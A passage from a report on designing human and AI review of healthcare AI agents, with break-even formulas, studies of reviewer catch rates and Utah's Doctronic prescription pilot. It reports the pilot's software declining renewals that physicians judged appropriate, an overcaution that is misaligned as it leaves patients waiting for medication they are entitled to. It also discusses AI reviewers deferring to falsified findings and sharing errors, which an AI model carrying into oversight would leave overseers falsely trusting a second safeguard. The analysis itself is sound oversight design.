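These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The first group includes software that triages emergency patients, and the second includes medical devices. An American hospital that treats patients only in the United States generally has no duties under the Act, though it may buy from vendors that do.

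Awareness is a weak requirement, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training that covered this risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a more basic criticism from the scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that policies requiring human oversight therefore legitimize faulty systems. The experiments support a milder version of this criticism, because physicians caught between a fifth and three-fifths of the errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a hospital that wants one must set and measure it itself.

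### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, and it can read all forty of the hip patient's documents. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of AI reviewers modeled on a hospital hierarchy, with nurse, physician and specialist agents in three tiers. Each agent that reviews a case gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with comments, and a final agent weighs all the opinions.

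On a test of medical triage, the tiered system did modestly better than the alternatives, scoring 62.0% compared with 53.2% for a single model and 54.1% for a simple majority vote, but more than a third of its answers were still wrong. The small gain from majority voting suggests that extra opinions add little without some structure. In a separate study, timely feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The system often escalated cases to a human because its agents were highly confident that the case was dangerous. A hospital that escalates only the cases where an agent is unsure would miss these.

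These are scores on benchmark questions, not catch rates for an agent's live decisions. The main comparison also used a single underlying model, so it can't show whether models from different companies would catch each other's mistakes. The comparison of 71 models found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In the example of 400 items a day, one error gets past the person each day. If a second AI independently caught half of what the person missed, an error would get through every other day on average. If it made the same mistakes as the first agent, one would still get through every day, and the hospital would wrongly believe it had two safeguards.

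AI reviewers can also defer too much. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the physician's in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen them, and in 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, tested whether AI imaging agents would defend their own reading against a false finding. Whether they did depended partly on who had supposedly supplied the finding. A second AI should therefore get the patient's records without the first agent's decision, and software can then compare the two answers.

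The evidence best supports using a second AI to direct a person's attention, as the traffic light did in the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. That trial used three models from different families, which should reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. Half the cases contained planted errors, so warnings were often right. If only one item in 200 had an error, a checker that reviewed about 400 items a day and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones would raise about 20 false alarms a day and find at most two errors. Reviewers might soon ignore its flags, as doctors often ignore drug alerts.

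## Weighing benefit against risk to decide where to add review

After filling in the decision register and running a shadow trial, a leader knows what harm an error in each decision could do, roughly how often the agent makes one, and roughly how many of those errors a reviewer would catch. None of these alone is enough to decide whether to add a reviewer. An error rate of 1 in 100 may justify review for one decision but not for another, because the harm from an error and the effort of a review vary by decision.

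A leader can weigh them in four steps:

1. Set fixed limits on what the software may decide alone, whatever its error rate.
2. For each remaining decision, compare four options: no agent, the agent alone, the agent with every case reviewed, and the agent with only flagged cases reviewed.
3. Check how far the estimates would have to move to change the answer.
4. If the chosen reviews need more time than the reviewers have, start with the reviews that prevent the most harm per hour.

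### Setting the fixed limits

The law sometimes requires a person to make the decision, whatever the balance of benefit and risk. In Medicare Advantage and several states, a qualified person must make any adverse determination, however accurate the insurer's software is.

An organization can also set its own limits. For example, a hospital might decide that its prior-authorization agent may never hold back an urgent request, because a patient could die while nobody knows the request is waiting. It could then have the system, rather than the agent, send every incomplete urgent request straight to a nurse.

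A limit can also be a maximum error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software may act alone only if the highest plausible rate of each critical kind of error is below a set maximum. The workflow's owner must choose that maximum before the test and may not relax it after seeing the results.

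Lonkar argues for separate limits because a good average can hide a disastrous weakness. Suppose urgency makes up a tenth of an agent's test score. An agent that is always wrong about urgency and perfect at everything else scores 90%, while one that is 80% accurate at everything scores 80%. The first agent ranks higher, although no hospital could safely use it. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and reports no test on real documents, but this part of the argument is arithmetic and applies to any agent.

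The list of fixed limits should be short, because each one takes up reviewers' time even if the review achieves little.

### Comparing four options

The "no agent" option has its own drawbacks: it takes staff time, keeps patients waiting, allows staff errors and leaves some work undone. If a hospital's staff have time to appeal only the largest denials, other patients are left with bills that an appeal might have removed. An agent that drafts the remaining appeals could do a lot of good even if some of its drafts are weak.

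The loss from an error should include only the harm that gets past later safeguards. If a pharmacist corrects most of an agent's dosing errors, the average loss per error is much lower than the loss from an overdose that reaches the patient. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of software for palliative care, similarly reduces the software's estimated benefit to account for clinicians who would have done the right thing without an alert.

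### When reviewing every case pays

The comparison between the agent alone and review of every case depends on seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The agent's error rate | 1% |
| L | Average loss from an error that the reviewer does not catch | Varies by decision |
| d | The reviewer's catch rate | 60% |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time per case | $8 |
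| w | Cost of the delay per case | $2 |
| f | The reviewer's false overturn rate | 1% |
| M | Average loss from a false overturn | $100 |

If the agent acts alone, the average loss per case is p·L. If someone reviews every case, the hospital pays c + w each time. The reviewer misses some errors, which leaves a loss of p·(1 − d)·L. The reviewer also wrongly changes some correct decisions, which adds (1 − p)·f·M. Review is therefore worthwhile if

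p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs, including the harm it causes. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate, above which reviewing every case does more good than it costs:

(c + w + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

The formula assumes that catching an error removes the whole loss. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A hospital should therefore use a catch rate measured under normal working conditions.

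Simpler versions of the rule leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard cost-loss model, which recommends review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it would prevent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. If review costs $10 and an error costs $600, the agent should escalate whenever that estimate is below 98.3%, which means the chance of an error is above 1.7%.

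The break-even rate for the same decision rises to about 3% if the reviewer catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct decisions. A leader who assumes reviewers are perfect will therefore order too much review.

### Three decisions from the register

This example uses three decisions from the prior-authorization agent's register: whether to ask for an urgent review, which records to attach, and when to tell a patient that the insurer has received the request. "Approved" and "denied" messages need a separate row because families act on them. The example assumes that the agent gets each decision wrong 1% of the time, and its dollar figures are invented.

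| Decision | Loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Best choice at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or standard request | $5,000 | 0.37% | Review every case |
| Which records to attach | $600 | 3.0% | Review only a flagged tenth |
| "Received" messages | $40 | 44% | No case-by-case review |

In 1,000 requests, the agent makes ten errors and the reviewer catches six, which saves $30,000. The reviews cost $10,000, and the reviewer's mistakes in overturning correct decisions cost about another $1,000. Review therefore leaves the hospital and its patients about $19,000 better off.

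**Records.** Catching six errors now saves only $3,600, so reviewing all 1,000 requests, at a cost of about $11,000, isn't worth it. But suppose a simple rule, such as flagging unusually long charts, picks out 100 of the requests, and the agent is wrong in six of them. Reviewing those 100 costs about $1,090 and catches 3.6 errors on average, which saves $2,160. The other 900 requests contain four errors (0.44%), so they can go out without review.

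The 60% catch rate assumes that the reviewer can see what the agent left out, not only the attached records.

A mistaken "received" message usually leads to a phone call. Having a person review each message would cost more than it saved, even if the agent were wrong a third of the time. Automatically comparing each message with the status on the insurer's website would be cheaper and probably more reliable.

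Comparing all four options also requires estimates of the cost and error rate for staff working without the agent. Suppose their time and the patient's wait cost $12 per case, and staff are wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the average cost per case if flagging works equally well for each decision. This cost includes harm from errors but not the price of the agent.

| Option | Urgency | Records | "Received" messages |
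|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $112.00 | $24.00 | $12.80 |
| Agent alone | $50.00 | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| Agent, every case reviewed | $30.99 | $13.39 | $11.15 |
| Agent, flagged tenth reviewed | $33.09 | $4.93 | $1.35 |

Not using the agent can also be the best option. If staff were wrong about urgency in only 0.3% of cases, working without the agent would cost $27 per case, less than any option that uses it.

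### Choosing which cases to flag

Reviewing flagged cases works only if errors are more common among them than among the other cases. A more sophisticated way of flagging cases is not always better, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They used a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, and compared ways of choosing which of 1,208 daily predictions to send to an expert. In their main scenario, the penalty was 100 units for a missed warm day, three for a false alarm and one for a review.

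| Method | Share of days reviewed | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, with the model's cutoff adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review when the model's own confidence is low | 31% | 0.416 |
| Review based on six kinds of warning signal | 44% | 0.567 |
| The better of two earlier hand-made rules | 55% | 0.814 |

The six-signal method was slightly better at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong, but it cost more because it sent too many days for review. Both hand-made rules did worse than no review. This was one task with invented costs, and an agent's stated confidence may be less reliable than this model's. Still, these results are a good reason to try a simple flag first and compare it with no review.

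The cutoff for review should also depend on the software's decision. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the river model classified as safe was worth checking if the chance of an error was above 1%, because a missed danger counted as a loss of 100 units. For days classified as dangerous, the cutoff was 33%. Similarly, marking an urgent request as routine does far more harm than the reverse. A nurse could therefore check the requests that the agent marked as routine, while those marked as urgent went out immediately, which would also avoid delaying the patients who most need quick care.

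### What would change the answer

The 60% catch rate is optimistic, since physicians in experiments caught about 20% to 60% of AI errors. The table shows how the break-even error rate changes with the catch rate.

| Catch rate | $5,000 loss (urgency) | $600 loss (records) | $40 loss (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 9.1% | Review never pays |
| 30% | 0.73% | 6.1% | 85% |
| 60% | 0.37% | 3.0% | 44% |
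| 90% | 0.24% | 2.0% | 30% |

For urgency, reviewing only the flagged tenth of cases becomes the best option once the catch rate falls to about 50%, because the remaining cases no longer justify the reviewer's time. Below 22%, reviewing every case is worse than no review. For records, even reviewing the flagged tenth stops being worthwhile once the catch rate falls to about 30%. A hospital with poor reviewers may therefore gain more from improving their screens and training than from having them read more cases.

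The size of the loss matters just as much. With a 60% catch rate and a 1% error rate, reviewing every case pays once the average loss from a mistake is above about $1,830. A leader who is unsure whether a mistake costs $3,000 or $8,000 doesn't need a better estimate, because review pays at either figure. If the range is $1,000 to $3,000, a better estimate is worth the effort because review pays only in part of that range.

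The break-even rate also determines how large a trial has to be. By the rule of three, a hospital would need about 820 urgency decisions without an error to show that the agent's error rate is below 0.37%. For the attached records, about 100 error-free decisions would show that the rate is below 3%. An error-free trial of 250 cases could therefore justify ending routine review of the attached records, but not of urgency decisions.

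### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades to decide when to treat and when to test. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating a patient does as much good as harm on average. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

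*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the idea to patients who could have a test first. The doctor should neither test nor treat below a "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above a higher "test-treatment" threshold. The test is useful only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does.

Reviewing an agent's decision is like running a test for error. The catch rate corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and the false overturn rate corresponds to its false positive rate. If we ignore the reviewer's time and the delay, the break-even formula becomes the formula for the testing threshold. The upper threshold roughly corresponds to the agent error rate above which it makes more sense to give the case to a person from the start than to have someone check the agent's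 answer.

Clinicians' intuitive treatment thresholds can differ greatly from calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies. The calculated threshold was generally a 2% to 3% probability of TB, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, while their own estimates of the harms implied 2.8%. Those estimates were close to published ones, so the gap seems to come from how the health professionals combined them.

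A committee that decides by feel where to add review could make the same mistake. But intuition may reflect things that a calculation leaves out. When the researchers in Rwanda included cost and the regret of harming a patient through needless treatment, the calculated threshold rose to 11.9%. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its results often seem implausible. If a break-even rate surprises experienced staff, the leader should check whether the calculation left out a cost or harm before overruling them.

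Decision-curve analysis, a method from 2006 for judging tests and prediction models, uses the same reasoning. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define a test's net benefit as its true positives minus its false positives, with the false positives multiplied by an "exchange rate" that reflects how much less a false alarm matters than a missed disease. They also subtract a "test harm" if the test itself is a burden.

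For a reviewer, the exchange rate is M/L and the test harm is (c + w)/L. In the urgency example, the net benefit per case is 0.0060 − 0.0002 − 0.0020, or 0.0038. Reviewing 1,000 requests does as much good as correcting 3.8 errors at no cost. At $5,000 per error, that is the same $19,000. This version needs only ratios, so it helps when people won't put a dollar value on harm.

### Risk matrices and priority scores

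Many organizations would use a risk matrix to decide where to add review. It is a grid for rating each risk as low, medium or high based on its likelihood and severity. Kandikatla and Radeljić use a variant to choose the level of human oversight. They rate how much influence the AI has on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. An AI that schedules patients' appointments gets medium influence and low consequence, so people only monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. That is reasonable for most appointments, but the missed rebooking at the VA clinic in Columbus could have received the same rating.

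Matrices can also rank risks incorrectly, as Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Suppose a matrix divides error rates at 1% and 5%, and losses per error at $100 and $1,000. One decision has an error rate of 0.9% and a loss of $10,000 per error, so it costs $90 per case on average. It gets a middle rating because its error rate is in the lowest band and its loss is in the highest. Another decision has an error rate of 6%, in the highest band, and a loss of $150 per error, in the middle band. It gets a higher rating than the first, although it costs only $9 per case on average.

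Moving the dividing lines would fix this pair but could misplace others. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) attributes the inconsistency to these lines being chosen arbitrarily. According to Talbot (2018), Cox also concluded that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Priority scores have a similar weakness. HFMEA multiplies severity by probability, so an uncommon catastrophic failure (4 × 2) and a frequent moderate one (2 × 4) both score 8, though the first could kill a patient every few years and the second might lengthen a few hospital stays each year. The numbers are only ranks, so a severity of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a 2. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing such scales with measured quantities and ranges that show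 the uncertainty.

A bigger problem for deciding where to add review is that neither method estimates whether a reviewer would catch the errors or what the checking would cost. A high rating shows only that a decision is dangerous. If reviewers catch almost nothing, the hospital should restrict the agent or redesign the step instead of adding more reviewers.

Organizations keep using matrices partly because national and international standards have encouraged them. Matrices are also quick and need no data. Talbot discusses their limits at length but still finds that they prompt useful discussion, keep workshops focused and bring some consistency to how people rank risks. A team can sensibly use a matrix to decide which rows of the register to calculate first. It should also calculate any row where a single error could be catastrophic, whatever its color in the matrix.

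Cox noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Hospitals also have no trials showing whether the break-even rule improves decisions about AI agents. The rule's advantage is that anyone can see its assumptions and challenge them.

### Putting a price on harm

Health economists give a dollar value to lost health using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, though many clinicians will object to pricing a patient's lost recovery. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, for example, values a treatment by multiplying the QALYs gained by what the decision maker would pay for each, then subtracting the treatment's cost. If the hip patient loses the equivalent of 18 days in full health (about 0.05 QALY) because of a delayed rehabilitation stay, and the hospital values a QALY at $100,000, the loss is $5,000.

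The price put on preventing a death can decide whether a test is worthwhile. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated when to test patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, about 25% of the adults had malaria. When the researchers considered only deaths, a rapid test was worthwhile at any probability of malaria between 3% and 61%, so these patients should have been tested. When they added costs and valued a death averted at €3,150, the test was worth at most €0.64, less than its cost of €0.71, so they concluded that clinics should not use it. Many people would reject that valuation, and they can see it to dispute it because the researchers stated it.

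Instead of putting a dollar value on a missed error, a hospital could use the approach Vickers and colleagues describe and ask its physician adviser how many requests, at most, a perfect reviewer should read to correct one urgent request marked as routine. An answer of 500 gives a test harm of 1/500, the same as dividing a $10 review cost by a $5,000 loss. With a 1% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the actual reviewer would correct one error for every 167 requests read. That is fewer than 500, so the adviser should favor review.

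A hospital that leaves those 167 requests unread is implicitly valuing the correction of one error at less than about $1,830, even if no one there has chosen a figure.

### Who is behind the average

The break-even formula adds up losses no matter who suffers them. This can hide a group of patients for whom the agent works badly. Suppose 5% of patients need an interpreter, and the agent attaches the wrong records for 8% of them. The overall error rate could still be 1%, well below the break-even rate of 3%. If the hospital calculated the error rate for these patients separately, it would review all their requests.

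Whoever pays for a review is rarely the one harmed by the error. Reviewing a request costs the hospital $10, but most of the loss from a wrong request may fall on the patient. If the finance department estimates L, the loss from a wrong request, from the hospital's losses alone, it will conclude that very little review is worthwhile. The estimate has to include patients' losses, and someone who represents patients should help make it.

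Even then, two decisions with the same average loss can spread it very differently across patients. One might cost each of 1,000 patients $5, while the other might cost one of them $5,000 and the rest nothing. A hospital that considers the second worse can give large individual losses extra weight or cap them.

### Disasters too rare to estimate

A very rare disaster can account for most of the average loss. Suppose an error in attaching records usually costs $600, but one error in every 1,000 causes a disaster costing $1 million. The average loss rises to about $1,600 and the break-even rate falls to 1.1%, so an agent with a 1% error rate still doesn't need every case reviewed. If one error in every 500 causes such a disaster, the break-even rate is 0.7%, and the same agent does need every case reviewed. A trial of a few hundred cases is too small to show which disaster rate is correct.

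The hospital should not base its choice on a calculation that depends on such a number. Reviewers alone are also a weak defense, because most of them will never see the disaster. The hospital can instead make the disaster less likely, for example by having software block any upload in which the patient's name and date of birth don't match the request. If it cannot do that and the possible harm is severe enough, the decision belongs under the fixed limits.

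### When decisions compete for reviewers

A review that is worthwhile on its own may still have to wait, because the same nurses could be doing something more useful. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers use the term "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains once resources are limited. In one of their examples, a model identifies patients for intensive care when only three beds are available.

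The hospital should first turn percentages into numbers of cases, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for anyone setting a review policy. If the prior-authorization agent handles 1,000 requests a month, reviewing every urgency decision and a tenth of the record selections would require 1,100 reviews. At six minutes each, they would take 110 hours a month.

If the reviewers have less time than that, they should start with the reviews that save the most. Yu and colleagues prove that this order gives the lowest total cost for a given number of reviews, and that each further review saves no more than the one before. When reviews take different lengths of time, the hospital should rank them by savings per minute.

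| Group of cases | Reviews per month | Net saving per review | Total net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency, flagged tenth | 100 | $169 | $16,900 |
| Records, flagged tenth | 100 | $11 | $1,070 |
| Urgency, all other cases | 900 | $2 | $2,100 |

The first 200 reviews take about 20 hours and provide nearly 90% of the total saving. The other 900 are barely worthwhile, and a small drop in the catch rate would turn their saving into a loss. A hospital that is short of nurses could skip those 900 and lose little of the saving, provided it has checked that the flags find the errors.

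Overloading reviewers is worse than leaving some cases unreviewed. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive and later has to repair the errors it missed. Waiting time in the model depends on the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Adding a few more cases to a busy team's queue can therefore make every patient wait much longer.

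Bartolucci and Vivo also find that it is rational for busy reviewers to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In the break-even formula, congestion makes review less worthwhile by increasing the loss from delay and lowering the catch rate. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing reviewers, but it is a good reason to leave reviewers some spare time.

The number of flagged cases can also jump without warning. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to ten other river stations, a safeguard that detects unfamiliar data sent every case to the reviewer. That gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A hospital could have a similar jump in flagged cases after an insurer redesigns its forms, so it should decide beforehand which requests staff will handle without the agent and which can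 wait.

Sometimes no arrangement meets the fixed limits with the reviewers available. Under Lonkar's rule, the software then does not qualify to act alone. The hospital has to hire more reviewers, give the agent fewer kinds of cases, or keep the decision with its staff.

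## Kinds of review and how to loosen them: AI prescribing in Utah

The break-even rule assumes that a person checks cases before the agent acts. A hospital can also have someone read all cases, or a sample, afterward and relax the checks as evidence builds. Utah is trying this with software that renews prescriptions and, since October 2026, with software that writes new ones.

### Four kinds of review

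The table uses the example of an agent that renews prescriptions.

| Kind of review | What a person checks | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Harm from any error the reviewer catches | Harm from errors the reviewer misses, or from the wait |
| After each action | Every renewal, once it has gone out | Harm that takes longer to develop than the review takes | Harm from the first doses |
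| On a sample | A random share of renewals, such as 10% | Further harm from a fault that keeps recurring | Harm to patients outside the sample before someone finds the fault |
| On triggers | Renewals that meet a condition, such as a new side effect or a pharmacist's query | Harm in the cases that the trigger picks out in time | Harm from errors that set off no trigger |

Case-specific authorization requires a review before the agent acts. A trigger can lead to such a review if it stops the case in time. For example, when a patient requesting a blood thinner reports unusual bruising, the agent passes the request to a physician. A complaint is also a trigger, but it usually comes after the harm.

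Reviewing every case afterward takes a physician as much time as reviewing it beforehand, but the patient doesn't have to wait. The sooner the review happens, the better it protects the patient. Suppose an agent renews a blood pressure drug on Monday morning for someone whose pressure is now too low. A physician who reads the case at noon can phone the pharmacy before the patient collects the pills. If the physician reads it on Friday, the patient may already have fainted. A hospital that chooses this kind of review should set a deadline based on how quickly the harm could develop.

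### What a sample can detect

A reviewer who checks a sample of cases catches an error only if the agent makes one, the case is in the sample, and the reviewer notices the error. With a 2% error rate, a 10% sample and a 60% catch rate, the chance of this in any one case is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.0012. The first catch therefore comes after about 830 cases on average (1 ÷ 0.0012), by which time the agent has made about 17 errors. If someone reviewed every case after the agent's decision, the first catch would come after about 83 cases.

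The wait can easily be longer than the average. The reviewer has a 37% chance of having found nothing after 830 cases, and the hospital would need about 2,500 cases, including about 50 errors, to be 95% sure of catching one. For an error that the agent makes once in 1,000 cases, the average wait is nearly 17,000 cases.

Samples are better for detecting that an agent has become much worse. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a month and a physician reads 100 of them. At a 2% error rate, the physician would find about one error a month. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the physician would find about six. That should prompt an investigation, but the agent would have made about 100 errors that month.

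A hospital can also get more from the same 100 reviews by sampling some drugs more heavily than others. If 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a random 10% sample will include only about five of them. The physician could instead read all 50, plus 50 of the other 950.

### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under the Utah Code, the office can sign an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The agency that regulates the field must sign too, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement first lasts up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice and can end it at any time for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does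 not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

The state and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. A renewal takes four steps:

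1. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle.
2. The software checks the drug against Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

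The software may not start a drug or change a dose. The original list of about 190 permitted drugs excluded injections and controlled substances such as opioids. But it included drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

Most of the escalation rules are triggers. The software must hand over a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, if the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement gives no figures for those thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it back to a physician.

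A decision register needs a separate row for cases where the software cannot read the label or match it to the patient. The software then displays an apology and an email address for technical support. Nobody with medical training learns that the patient may be about to run out of a heart drug unless the patient asks for a physician.

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a long-term drug is still right. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found the guardrails meaningful but also pointed to limited evidence before deployment.

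### Three phases, and a disagreement about the second

The agreement loosens review in three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterward.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyze the escalated cases each quarter.

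Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and HLTH (2026) both report that physicians check only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement is the better authority, and it describes clinician review soon after the software issues a prescription, as does the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The 10% figure may come from phase three. If the agent made 20 errors in 1,000 renewals, and physicians caught 60% of the errors in the cases they read, they would catch 12 by reading every case and about one by reading a tenth of them.

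The state has since changed when phase two begins. In the FAQ, the AI office explains that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

This is an improvement because, under the old rule, the first 250 prescriptions might have included only eight for blood thinners, and the agent could then have renewed blood thinners on its own based on its record with allergy pills. A drug group that few patients ask for may now stay in phase one for a long time, as it should, because there is little evidence about how the agent handles it.

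While a drug group is in phase one, a physician approves each renewal, so the agent is at A2 for those drugs. It reaches A3 only in phase two. The whole pilot was still in phase one in mid-2026. Its first term ended in October, and it could continue only with a new decision by the AI office.

### What the physicians' agreement shows

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, which the table converts to numbers of requests to make them easier to follow. The real sample was small, so the table shows only the proportions.

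| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| – First physician agreed | 655 |
| – First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| – Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Software did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| – Physician agreed | 193 |
| – Physician found the software overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or the second agreed with 97%. The 97% figure makes the software look better than it should, because only the disputed cases went to a second physician. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals the first one agreed with, if asked to review them.

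Neither figure measures accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were judging the software's recommendation, which exposed them to automation bias, and they relied on information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem and the software did not ask, both the software and the physician could wrongly approve the renewal. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, since a physician who wants more information has not necessarily found a mistake.

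The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This suggests that the software's recommendations were within the normal range of medical opinion, and that physicians differ enough on these cases to make one physician's view a poor standard for judging the software.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because physicians were approving every renewal. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical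 users were unlikely to be harmed.

The state has started an independent evaluation. A convincing evaluation would have physicians from outside the company review patients' full medical records without seeing the software's recommendations. It would also track what happened to patients, including those whose renewals the software did not approve.

The 87 overly cautious decisions also matter, because a patient who waits for a physician may miss doses. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But with a looser setting, the system would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed should not go ahead. If it approved ten of them, unsupported renewals would rise from 22 to 32 per 1,000.

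### Weighing access against missing records

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out the benefits and risks of requiring Doctronic to see a patient's medical record before renewing a drug (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it may not show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a doctor's decision to stop a drug.

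The hip patient could run into this problem if she goes home with apixaban, which her surgeon wants her to take for five weeks. The plan to stop is in her discharge notes, but Surescripts shows only that a pharmacy filled the prescription. If she misremembers the plan and asks for more, the software could renew a drug that she no longer needs and that raises her risk of bleeding.

Missing medication also causes harm. The office cites estimates that it contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software can renew a prescription in minutes. The office also points out that ordinary renewals often happen without the patient's full record. Telehealth doctors rarely have one, clinicians covering for colleagues may approve a queue of requests with little individual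 review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file.

The office then compared three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a drug only if it obtains the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video visit.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but a patient can decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** nothing changes.

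It recommended option B, arguing that A would add little safety and would exclude some of the people the pilot could help most. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The memorandum rightly compares the software with existing care. It also acknowledges that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the kind of care the pilot provides. But the case for option B has several weaknesses.

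The 125,000 deaths are a national total with many causes. Doctronic's other founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. Nobody has estimated how many missed doses the pilot prevents. The office acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

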